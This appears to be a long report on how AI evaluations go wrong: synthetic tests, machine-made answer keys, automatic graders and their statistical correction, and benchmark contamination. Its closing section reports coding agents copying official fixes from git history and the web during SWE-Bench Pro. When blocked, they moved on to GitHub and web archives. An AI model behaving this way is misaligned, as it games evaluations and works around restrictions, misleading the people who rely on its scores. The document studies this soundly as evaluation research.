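Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Suppose two tests rank five models identically except that they swap the top two. Each of the two moves one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, a company looking for the best model would choose a different one depending on the test. With ten models, the same swap gives a ρ of 0.99.

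YourBench achieved a perfect 1.00. Shashidhar and colleagues used it to recreate seven subjects from the exam MMLU, working from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each subject took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. They then gave both versions to eight models. The averages below are calculated from the published subject scores:

| Model | MMLU | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
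| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models rank in the same order on the synthetic version as on MMLU, but some of that was luck. On the synthetic version, the models in second, third and fourth place are about half a point apart, and those in fifth and sixth are 0.4 apart, while the standard error of each average is just under 1 point. If chance alone had decided the order within these two groups, the ranking would have matched MMLU's only one time in twelve (1/6 × 1/2). Even if both groups had come out in reverse order, though, the correlation would have been 0.88.

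The rank correlation probably stayed so high because the eight models differ so much in strength. Their MMLU averages span 35 points, and almost any test of general knowledge would put Llama 2 7B last and Qwen2.5 72B near the top. In social science, the rank correlation is 0.88 across all eight models but exactly 0 across the four best. Three of those four score within a quarter of a point of each other on the synthetic version, so their order there means very little. Someone choosing between leading models would need the test to separate them.

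Shashidhar and colleagues also report a much lower rank correlation of 0.30 across all 56 combinations of model and subject. Within individual subjects, the correlations run from about 0.8 to 0.98. The overall figure is lower because the synthetic version changed which subjects look difficult. The best model's score fell from 91% to 52% in social science but rose from 81% to 83% in anatomy. A user would therefore get different results from the two tests when looking for that model's weak subjects.

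The social science scores are suspicious in themselves. Seven of the eight models scored 46–52%, after scoring 80–92% on the original. When a small 2023 model and a large 2024 model both get about half the questions right, many of those questions may be unclear, wrongly keyed or about details that no model is likely to remember.

Gill and colleagues' results also show that two versions of a test can rank models identically but give very different scores. On DROP, the rank correlation between the two versions is 1.0, but every score is at least 16 points higher on the synthetic version, which would badly mislead anyone using it to decide whether a model was good enough for a job. On CondaQA, the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.3, and GPT-4o moves from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot yet replace human-written ones even for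 comparing models. But judging by the percentages, each version of CondaQA has only about 100 questions, which means a standard error of about 4 points. The five models lie within 11 points of each other on the human version and 8 on the synthetic one, so their order was uncertain on both. The correlations for DROP and CondaQA are also each based on only five models, so neither is strong evidence of how well synthetic tests rank models.

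Majurski and Matuszek tested thirteen models on synthetic questions based on passages from 12 existing collections of questions. The models' rankings on the synthetic multiple-choice questions and on the human-written ones had a correlation of 0.91, while their scores had a correlation of 0.74. Part of this difference arises because the first figure uses each model's average over all the collections, which reduces noise, and the second uses each collection separately. For open questions, where the model has to write its own answer, the rank correlation was only 0.61. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, since a language model had reworded most of the human questions and written most of their wrong options. In a more demanding trial, they used free textbooks to recreate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the rank correlation was 0.83.

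The average rank correlation between Wan and colleagues' simulated workers and GDPval was 0.67. In a ranking of ten models, a model's position would typically differ by about two places between the tests. To check whether general ability could explain the agreement, Wan and colleagues also measured how well existing benchmarks predict GDPval scores. The simulated requests predicted them at least as well in most comparisons, though not every advantage was statistically significant. The requests therefore seem to measure something about particular occupations, but a good part of the correlation is probably due to some models being better at nearly everything.

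### When two tests share a bias

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a fault. If the MMLU questions and the Wikipedia pages behind the synthetic version were both in the models' training data, models that had memorised more would do better on both tests. The high correlation would then partly reflect memorisation.

Results from Wan and colleagues suggest that synthetic tests share something beyond the ability they are meant to measure. They tested models on synthetic requests for 20 work activities that also had real requests, and for 20 others that had none. The average rank correlation was 0.67 between synthetic and real requests for the same activities, and 0.86 between synthetic requests for different activities. A model's rank thus depended more on whether another model had written the requests than on which work they were about. Majurski and Matuszek found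 a similar pattern with open questions. The rank correlation was 0.97 between two synthetic tests based on different documents, but 0.61 between synthetic and human-written questions. Their multiple-choice questions showed no such gap, with 0.91 in both cases, so the effect may depend on free-form responses.

Some of the traits that synthetic tests share may favour the model that wrote them. *Silencer* (2025) found that models are overrated on tests they generate themselves, for three reasons. A model phrases questions in a way it easily understands, chooses subjects it is good at, and supplies answer keys that match its own mistakes. The answer keys had the largest effect. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a related bias in translation tests. The bias was stronger when the model wrote the source text in a language with little training data, probably because it used a few familiar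 patterns that it could translate well.

Mixing questions from several models, as YourBench does, reduces any one model's advantage but not the effect of habits they all share. A stricter trial of a synthetic test would compare models of similar ability and look at their scores as well as their ranking. It could also include a model given extra training in one subject, such as contract law. The training should raise the model's score on a synthetic law test but leave its score on a nursing test about the same. A test that only measures general ability would fail this check, even if it correctly ranked eight models of very different sizes.

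### Whether a model can write items beyond its own ability

Better models seem to write better items, although the evidence is partly circular. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had five models write tasks for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop. Three automatic graders rated the stronger models' tasks as more consistent and more complex in nearly every comparison, but Koren and colleagues validated the graders largely by assuming that stronger models write better tasks. One person also rated 50 tasks, and these ratings correlated moderately with the graders' (0.32 to 0.67). Two of the graders scored human-written tasks about the same as those from the two smallest models. One reason is that the human-written tasks typically specify only the final outcome, not each step the agent should take, so the ratings partly depend on format.

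A model's general ability does not guarantee that it will write good test items. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, open questions written by GPT-4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human-written ones, compared with 0.85 for those written by the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

A language model can write questions that it cannot answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic DROP questions, yet it got both questions right in only 56% of the pairs. Those questions worked as a test because people had supplied the answers. A model that works alone must also produce a correct answer key. For questions it could not otherwise answer, it can do this only if it has some advantage over the model being tested.

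One such advantage is a *known document*. The model writing the questions is given the dosing guideline, and the tested model is not. Even a modest model can write a question about the dose and copy the answer from the guideline, while a much stronger model that has never seen the guideline has to guess. Majurski and Matuszek base their method on this asymmetry. The questions are hard mainly because the tested model lacks information, so the test measures knowledge of the document more than reasoning. The advantage disappears if the tested model can find the guideline on the web.

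Majurski and Matuszek say that their method is not yet suitable for evaluating the most capable models. Their error rate of 7.5% helps explain why, since small differences between the best models may come from the faulty items.

The writer can also have an advantage when it builds the question from the answer. For example, a model can write down a complicated function, differentiate it using routine rules, then give the derivative and ask for the original function. Finding the original can be very difficult, but a program can check any response by differentiating it. Similarly, a model can put a bug into working software and use the project's existing tests to check the repair, although weak or over-strict tests would cause the same problems as in SWE-bench. With a reliable check, neither the writer nor the grader needs to be as capable as the model being tested.

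This method works only for tasks whose solution can be written first and checked by a program. Nobody can start from a good reply to a worried parent and work backwards to a harder question, and no program can confirm that the advice is safe. The same is true of most GDPval tasks for nurses and lawyers. A model can write requests of this kind cheaply, but someone competent still has to decide what counts as a good response.

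## Labels and grades produced by language models

A language model can also do the expert's work, either by writing the answer key before a test or by grading the responses afterwards. Until someone corrects it, a wrong answer in the key penalises every model that answers the question correctly. A grader's mistakes depend on the response, so they can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### MedCalc-Bench and its machine-made answer key

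MedCalc-Bench is a public test of medical calculation with 11,100 items. Each item pairs a patient's case, taken from a published article, with a question about one of 55 standard scores. One score, LACE, estimates the risk of death or an unplanned return to hospital soon after discharge. A patient scores 11 if they stayed four days (4 points), came in as an emergency (3 points), have an illness index of 2 (2 points) and visited the emergency department twice in the past six months (2 points).

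For this benchmark, GPT-3.5 matched cases with questions, and GPT-4 extracted the facts needed for each score. Hand-written programs then calculated the scores, which serve as the answer key. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the key.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) audited the 1,047 test items, which the benchmark's makers had already reviewed by hand, and found faults at every stage. In one item, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin and recorded a value no patient could have. A program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one feature twice. Another item had no right answer because it required a correction meant for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

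The audit had three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each label along with the facts and formula behind it. It did this five times per item, and an item was suspect if at least four runs objected. This flagged 279 items, or 26.6%. A physician checked seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.
2. The same model recalculated each score five times from the case and question alone, without seeing the original label. The runs agreed closely enough to give 887 items a new label. For 66 of these the new label was "not computable", and another 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. Together they make 286 disputed items, or 27.3% of the test.
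3. Three physicians recalculated the scores for 50 items, one physician per item.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The close match between the first two phases is weak support, since Gemini could misread the same scoring rule both times. The physicians' answers are better evidence, matching the recomputed label on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and the original label on 10 (20%).

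### What the 50 items can and cannot show

All 50 items came from the 286 disputed ones, so they were not a random sample of the test. Ye and colleagues ranked items by how far the two labels differed, counting "not computable" as the largest possible difference, and sampled from that list to suit the physicians' specialties. The sample shows that the recomputed label is clearly better when the two conflict badly. The 20% and 74% do not measure the overall accuracy of MedCalc-Bench's key and Gemini's.

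The sample also allows a rough check on the 27%. If 80% of all the disputed labels were wrong, about 229 labels, or 22% of the test, would be wrong. The share could be even lower, because the physicians saw the most extreme disputes. But the comparison with the physicians counted whole-number scores below 20 as matching if they were one point apart, so some of the ten "matching" labels would still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong under the benchmark's 5% rule. There may also be errors among the 160 items that got no new label, and among those where Gemini and the original key made the same mistake. A reasonable estimate is that the audit found errors in about a fifth of the test's labels. A total of 27% is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support saying "at least" 27%.

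Some of the 13 mismatches between the physicians and the new labels may not have been Gemini's errors. Many cases describe a patient over weeks without specifying the day on which to calculate the score. Official rules also change. To convert a methadone dose above 60 mg a day to morphine, older US guidance on opioids used a factor of 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. With only one physician per item, the audit can't separate such disagreements from mistakes.

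### Effects on scores and training

Ye and colleagues graded four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 relabelled items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. But physicians had recalculated only 50 of the new labels, and nearly all the others came from Gemini. Some of the gain may come from models making the same choices as Gemini, whether or not those choices are right.

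The physicians' answers give an idea of how much. Only the 286 disputed items can change a score by much. A gain of 16 points across 887 items means that a model matched the new label on about 142 more items than it matched the old one, or 50% of the disputed items. A gain of 23 points means 71%. The physicians matched the new label on 27 more of their 50 items than they matched the old one, or 54%. The lower end of the range is therefore easier to believe, although the physicians' 50 items were unusually contentious.

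Developers also train models on such labels, so Ye and colleagues tested the effect on training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both copies initially scored 28% on the 50 physician-labelled items. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%.

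On 50 items, that gap is about seven answers. The published confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points looks too narrow for so few items, and probably reflects only the variation between successive versions of the same two models. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 items, but scoring against Gemini's labels favours the copy trained on them. On three related medical tests, the gap was about one point. Better labels probably make a better model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

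### How well automatic graders match experts

GDPval's human grading is slow, so OpenAI also trained a model to compare deliverables in the experts' place. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the model agrees with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. They do not consider it a full substitute and still recommend human graders.

The five-point gap makes the grader look better than it is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 82% of experts would prefer one deliverable on every task. A grader that agrees with a random expert 66% of the time picks the majority's choice on 75% of tasks, compared with 82% for a single expert (0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66). Running the automatic grader several times would not close the gap, since it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

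Other researchers have started to rely on such graders for GDPval's tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much economic value models produce per unit of energy, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each deliverable was at least as good as an expert's. The grader's decisions matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the grader could be as good as a human expert or only slightly better than chance. Three automatic graders from different companies agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but they may share biases that experts do not.

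### Graders that favour their own work

A model may prefer its own responses because they are better, so researchers need an outside judgement of the same responses to detect *self-preference*. If a model prefers its own response in 60% of pairs and experts prefer it in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

Epoch AI has tested language models on the kind of work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models averaged 65% on the rubric. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. A model that graded its own work as meeting that standard would therefore have been wrong, at least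 by this one organisation's idea of good work.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. Using a grader from another company avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but it does not remove general biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever response comes first.

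### How an impartial grader can reverse a ranking

Even a grader that doesn't favour any model can rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions when every tested model correctly answers all the questions the grader gets right and some that it gets wrong.

Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right. Of the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so a model earns a mark there only by making the same mistake as the grader. If all of their wrong answers match the grader's, model A scores 95% and model B scores 85%.

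In practice, the ranking rarely reverses completely. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key to score ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed substantially, even though Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

This can happen even when a grader agrees closely with experts. A grader that agrees with them on 90% of responses can still overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without more information about its errors, its ranking is certain only for models more than 20 points apart. Ranking models two points apart with certainty would require agreement above 99%.

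### Correcting many machine grades with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that removes this bias using a small random sample of expert grades. The basic estimate is

average machine grade + average of (expert grade − machine grade)

The first average covers a large set of responses that only the machine has graded. The second covers the small sample that both have graded, and it estimates how far off the machine's grades are.

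In an invented example, a machine grades 10,000 of a model's responses and passes 68% of them. An expert and the machine both grade another 100:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 56 | 10 |
| Machine fails | 4 | 30 |

The expert passes 60 and the machine 66, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate is 68 − 6 = 62%.

This estimate gives full weight to the machine grades, but a poor grader adds more noise than information. A better version averages the corrected estimate with the expert's own 60%. With *n* responses graded by both and *N* by the machine alone, the best weight for the corrected estimate is

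λ = covariance of the two grades / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the machine grade)

Here the covariance is 0.56 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.164 and the variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so λ is about 0.72.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert grades alone | 60.0% | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 machine grades alone | 68.0% | 0.5 points |
| Machine grades with the full correction | 62.0% | 3.7 points |
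| Machine grades with the best weighting | 61.4% | 3.5 points |

The machine grades alone have by far the smallest standard error, but it doesn't account for their bias. The weighted estimate is about as precise as 198 expert grades would be, so adding the machine grades nearly doubles the effective number of expert grades.

More machine grades would barely help. Even with an unlimited number and the best weighting, the effective number of expert grades rises only by a factor of

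1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between expert and machine grades for the tested model. In the example *r* is about 0.7, so the limit is about 2. At 0.5 the factor is only 1.33, and at 0.9 it is 5.3. The uncertainty that remains comes from the correction, which only more expert grades can make more precise.

GDPval's automatic grader would save very little on this measure. If the model and the human each win half the time, with no ties, and the grader errs equally in both directions, agreement of 66% corresponds to *r* = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, and the gain is 11%. This would cut about $17,000 from the cost of a full evaluation of one model, estimated earlier at about $170,000. Halving the number of expert grades would require agreement of about 85%.

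### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove two results about such savings for pass-or-fail grades, when the responses that experts grade are chosen at random. The first is that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can do better than the weighted estimate above if it uses only the grades and does not model how they depend on the question. Under these conditions, the saving cannot exceed 1/(1 − *r*²).

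The second result concerns new models that may be better than the grader. Let *b* be the share of the model's responses that experts would pass, and *A* the share on which the machine agrees with the experts. If

0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*

then *r*² is at most 0.5, and machine grades can at most double the effective number of expert grades. When grading a response is about as hard as producing one, the condition means that the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades.

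For example, suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 questions, and the grader also makes 10 mistakes. The grader is most useful if it catches all 10 failures and its 10 mistakes are all rejections of good responses. Even then, only half of its 20 rejections are right. This gives an *r*² of 0.44 and a gain of 1.8. If the grader misses some of the failures, the gain is smaller.

The same level of agreement can therefore be much less useful as models improve. In the earlier example, the expert passed 60 of the model's 100 responses, and the grader agreed with the expert on 86. Suppose the expert passes 90 of a better model's responses, and the grader again agrees on 86, wrongly rejecting 10 good responses and accepting 4 bad ones. The correlation falls to 0.40, and the gain falls from 2 to 1.19. A grader that passed 90% of this model's responses at random would save nothing, despite its high raw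 agreement with the expert.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, a model's grades less than doubled the value of expert grades in almost every case. On MMLU, the exceptions came when the best models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, GPT-4's grades never doubled the value of expert grades, though they came close for some models. Gains were larger when grades were given as probabilities reflecting the grader's confidence, but they stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit of two for grades given as probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

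### When a grader escapes the limit

When a grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades, the limit on how much it can multiply the value of expert grades rises. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, the limit is 2/ε, so a grader with one-fifth of the model's errors could in principle multiply that value by up to ten. The practical gain is smaller. If the model fails 10% of the time and the grader errs on 2% of responses, even the most helpful pattern of errors gives a factor of 5.4. Older or cheaper models are the easiest to grade this way, and companies that use them to save money still need to test them.

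**Grading is much easier than doing the task.** A model may struggle to calculate the feverish child's paracetamol dose but easily check whether a response contains "12.5 ml". A modest model can therefore grade well with a pharmacist's rubric, though the pharmacist still has to write it. The advantage is smaller for a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", because the grader has to judge what counts as clear.

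*ClinConsensus* trained a version of Qwen3-8B to apply physicians' rubrics to Chinese medical cases. It used about 58,000 physician-labelled decisions on responses from 12 models, then tested the grader on responses from 11 others. Training a grader this way makes sense if it will be used for many evaluations. *ClinConsensus* nevertheless chose GPT-5.1 as its main grader, partly because GPT-5.1 had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels and partly because it passed fewer responses, which made the scores more conservative.

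**The evaluator knows something about the grader's errors.** The theorem assumes that each new model requires a fresh estimate of the bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's rates of correct and false passes into the calculation. The basic idea needs only simple algebra:

true pass rate = (machine pass rate − false-pass rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-pass rate)

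In the example with 100 responses, the machine grader passed 93% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. Its 68% pass rate on the large set therefore implies that about 63% of those responses were good. But if the next model makes subtler mistakes and the grader passes 40% of its bad responses, the same pass rate implies that only about 53% were good. Reusing the old error rates would overstate that model's score by 10 points, so this saving depends on the rates staying about the same from one model to the next.

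**Experts grade a chosen sample instead of a random one.** Dorner and colleagues tried dividing the items into groups and correcting each group separately, but this rarely raised the gain above two for leading models. *Metric Match*, by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), has a different purpose, which is to measure how closely a grader's scores follow the experts'. The method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the grader agrees with several other models on each. Experts then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer expert labels than random selection for the same accuracy. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average, but their typical error is smaller. The method works only if a subset that is typical of the grader's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement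 with experts.

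## How test items leak into models and how much that raises scores

Contamination can raise a model's score even if the answer key and the grader are perfect, but the size of the effect varies widely. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that four copies of each test question in the training data raised one model's accuracy by 15 points, while in another model the effect of 144 copies eventually disappeared.

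### Where learning ends and contamination begins

Every model learns from text that resembles its tests, and much of that is ordinary learning. A test score remains a fair measure if this text helps the model equally on the test and on new items of the same kind. If the text helps mainly on the test, the score becomes a misleading predictor of how the model would do on new items.

The clearest case of contamination is an exact copy of a test item, including its answer, in the training data. If the copy appears only once among trillions of words, the model may retain nothing from it and the score may be accurate, but the developer should still report the exposure.

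**An answer can leak without its question.** Suppose the training data includes a dosing table for the syrup that lists 12.5 ml for 20 kg. Knowing the table should count in a model's favour on a test of drug knowledge. But it is a leak on a test of arithmetic, because a model that recalls the answer from the table might fail if the syrup's strength changed. Programming benchmarks built from real bug reports have this problem on a large scale, because each project's public history contains the fix even if the test items are never published.

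**Reworded equivalents** are harder to classify. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is ordinary code that does this by a different method. The definition also includes examples that pose a more general problem than the test item, which other definitions exclude. A worked example showing how to convert any dose into a volume of syrup could therefore count as contamination, although most teachers would consider it normal teaching material.

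**Practice on the same style of problem** is often legitimate. MATH, a set of competition problems, comes with a separate training set for it. But practice can also teach the habits of one benchmark, such as the usual structure of its puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call it *shallow generalization* when scores rise on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. They accept that developers may reasonably try to train on every common task. A law firm that wants its contracts summarised has no reason to mind if the model has practised on thousands of similar ones. But they want developers to be open about such training, because the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar work.

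Researchers disagree most about when an answer found during the test counts as a leak. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, count a web page as a leak only if its clues derive from the test set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also count the original article on which the question was based. Under the narrower definition, an agent that finds this article has done good research.

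Programmers face the same difficulty, since looking things up is part of their job. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an agent that had to reconstruct a graphics program and found a similar, well-known program on its author's website. They conclude that this "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", because relating a new problem to a solved one is a core engineering skill. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, argues that open web access is fine if the benchmark's makers want to measure how well agents use it. A programmer who discovers that a later version already fixes the bug should use that fix, but a benchmark presented as a test of bug fixing should not give credit for it.

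### How items reach a model

Most leaks start with publication. Researchers post datasets on public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an open copy, as Han and colleagues point out. Papers and blogs quote items as examples. Medical exam questions also circulate on forums and revision sites, often with the answers. Developers then collect some of these pages when they gather web text for training.

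Test items can also get in when developers assemble data for the later stages of training. The developers of Olmo 3, whose training data is public, reported its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of that test, word for word, in the data for the model's final training stage. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

Test items can also leak through model-generated training data. Developers now use models to rephrase existing text on a large scale, and if that text includes a test item, the models produce reworded copies of it. Filters miss these copies because they mostly look for matching strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates they found, and none removed more than 6.5% of them.

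A leak can also pass from one model to another through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* reports that distillation usually removes most of the advantage a contaminated teacher gets from the leak. The exceptions were mainly on benchmarks whose test questions differ a lot from their training questions.

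Web search needs no training at all. An agent can find an item that somebody posted yesterday, long after its developers finished collecting data.

### A formula for the inflation

Suppose a share *c* of the items has leaked. The model's true score is *s*, and it scores *m* on the leaked items. Then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*s* + *cm*

With 20% of the items leaked, a true score of 60% and a score of 95% on the leaked items, the observed score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. The leak has added 7 points. Rearranging the formula gives the inflation directly:

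inflation = *c*(*m* − *s*)

Strong models gain less from the same leak, because they would have solved most of the leaked items anyway. If a better model has a true score of 90% and also scores 95% on leaked items, the leak raises its score by only 1 point, to 91%. The weaker model rises from 60% to 67%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 24. A leak that reaches only one model can reverse a ranking. If it reached only the weaker model, that model's 67% would put it above an uncontaminated model with a true score of 65%.

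The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, a model will do better on them even without the leak, and *m* − *s* will overstate the leak's effect. The best remedy is to test the model on the same items with and without the leak.

### Finding the answers on the web

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI recorded every page that three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved while answering three benchmarks, and checked those pages for copies of the tests hosted on Hugging Face. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale AI helped to organise, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2–4% on GPQA, a science test. In some cases an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

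When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak raised the overall score on *Humanity's Last Exam* by about 0.034 × 15, or half a point, which is small but could decide a close ranking. Copying also raises scores on the exam's faulty questions, because an agent that copies a wrong key earns a mark that an expert would not.

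Hugging Face was probably not the only source. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* and SimpleQA were lower than with open search, which suggests that later pages quoting or discussing the questions had helped. This evidence is only suggestive because Perplexity's date filter relies on incomplete information about when pages appeared. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's previews.

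Older tests leak more. Wang and colleagues gave six medical benchmarks to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect. The agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions they used from MedMCQA, an older set of medical entrance-exam questions, but only 1% of those from the newer MedXpertQA.

In the published MedMCQA results, the agent scored about 95% on questions whose answers it had found and 85% on the others, so the leak added an estimated 2.5 points to its overall score. Here *c* is large, but *m* − *s* is only about 10 points.

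Wang and colleagues put the greatest inflation at 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no suspicious link appeared in its search results. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its overall score by at most 2 points. The score on the 77 questions also has a standard error of nearly 5 points. On two of the other benchmarks, the same comparison would imply that leakage lowered the score.

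The share of leaked items also depends on the agent. Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to about 3% of the questions in MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from the same test.

### Copying fixes from the project's history

The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro originally came with their *git history*, a record of each project's changes. This record continued past the version the agent starts from and often included the official solution, which the agent could display with a single command.

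Adams and colleagues at the AI company Poolside noticed the problem when the score of a model in training improved by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the model had learned to look up the official solution. After Poolside removed the project's later history, agents went to its GitHub page, and after Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and other sites that distribute software.

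The fault affected more than one benchmark. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were exposed through the project history or web search. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repairing its own copy of the test. As late as November 2026, *Maco-RL* (2026) reported that models retrieved fixes in SWE-bench Verified and copied finished code from folders left behind in training tasks.

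Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how much retrieving fixes raises scores. A model reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones, mostly from the web and less often from the project history. Cursor then reran the test with the history removed and nearly all internet access blocked, and Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

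About 400 successful attempts had retrieved the fix, but the score dropped by only about 100 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it copied. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those with the site blocked. In the formula, *c* is 351/731, or 48%, *m* is 100% and *s* is 237/351, or 68%, so the inflation is about 16 points.

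Some tasks would have changed from pass to fail by chance, but chance can explain only a small part of the fall. Dan and colleagues cite another group's repair of the benchmark. After that group blocked the leaks, 186 of a model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

Copying the official fix also helps explain how models passed so many broken tasks, since that fix meets even the requirements missing from the instructions.

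Leaks of this kind distort comparisons because some models exploit them far more than others. The table shows Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with each model at its highest setting:

| Model | Open access | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
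| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but only 6 points higher in the sealed test, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from better access to answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also swap places in the ranking. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing under the sealed test's restrictions, which suggests that the other scores didn't fall because legitimate uses of the web were blocked. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it prefers its own private benchmark, but it also reported that its own model had the largest fall in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

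Reading the answer doesn't always change the result. According to VentureBeat, an audit by Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had read the solution in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts reviewed. Yet in Cursor's test, the same model lost less than a point when it could no longer read solutions. Either it could have solved nearly all of those tasks anyway, or it copied less under Cursor's instructions. Jain notes that the prompt's wording affects copying, which increased when Cursor told models to keep working without stopping.

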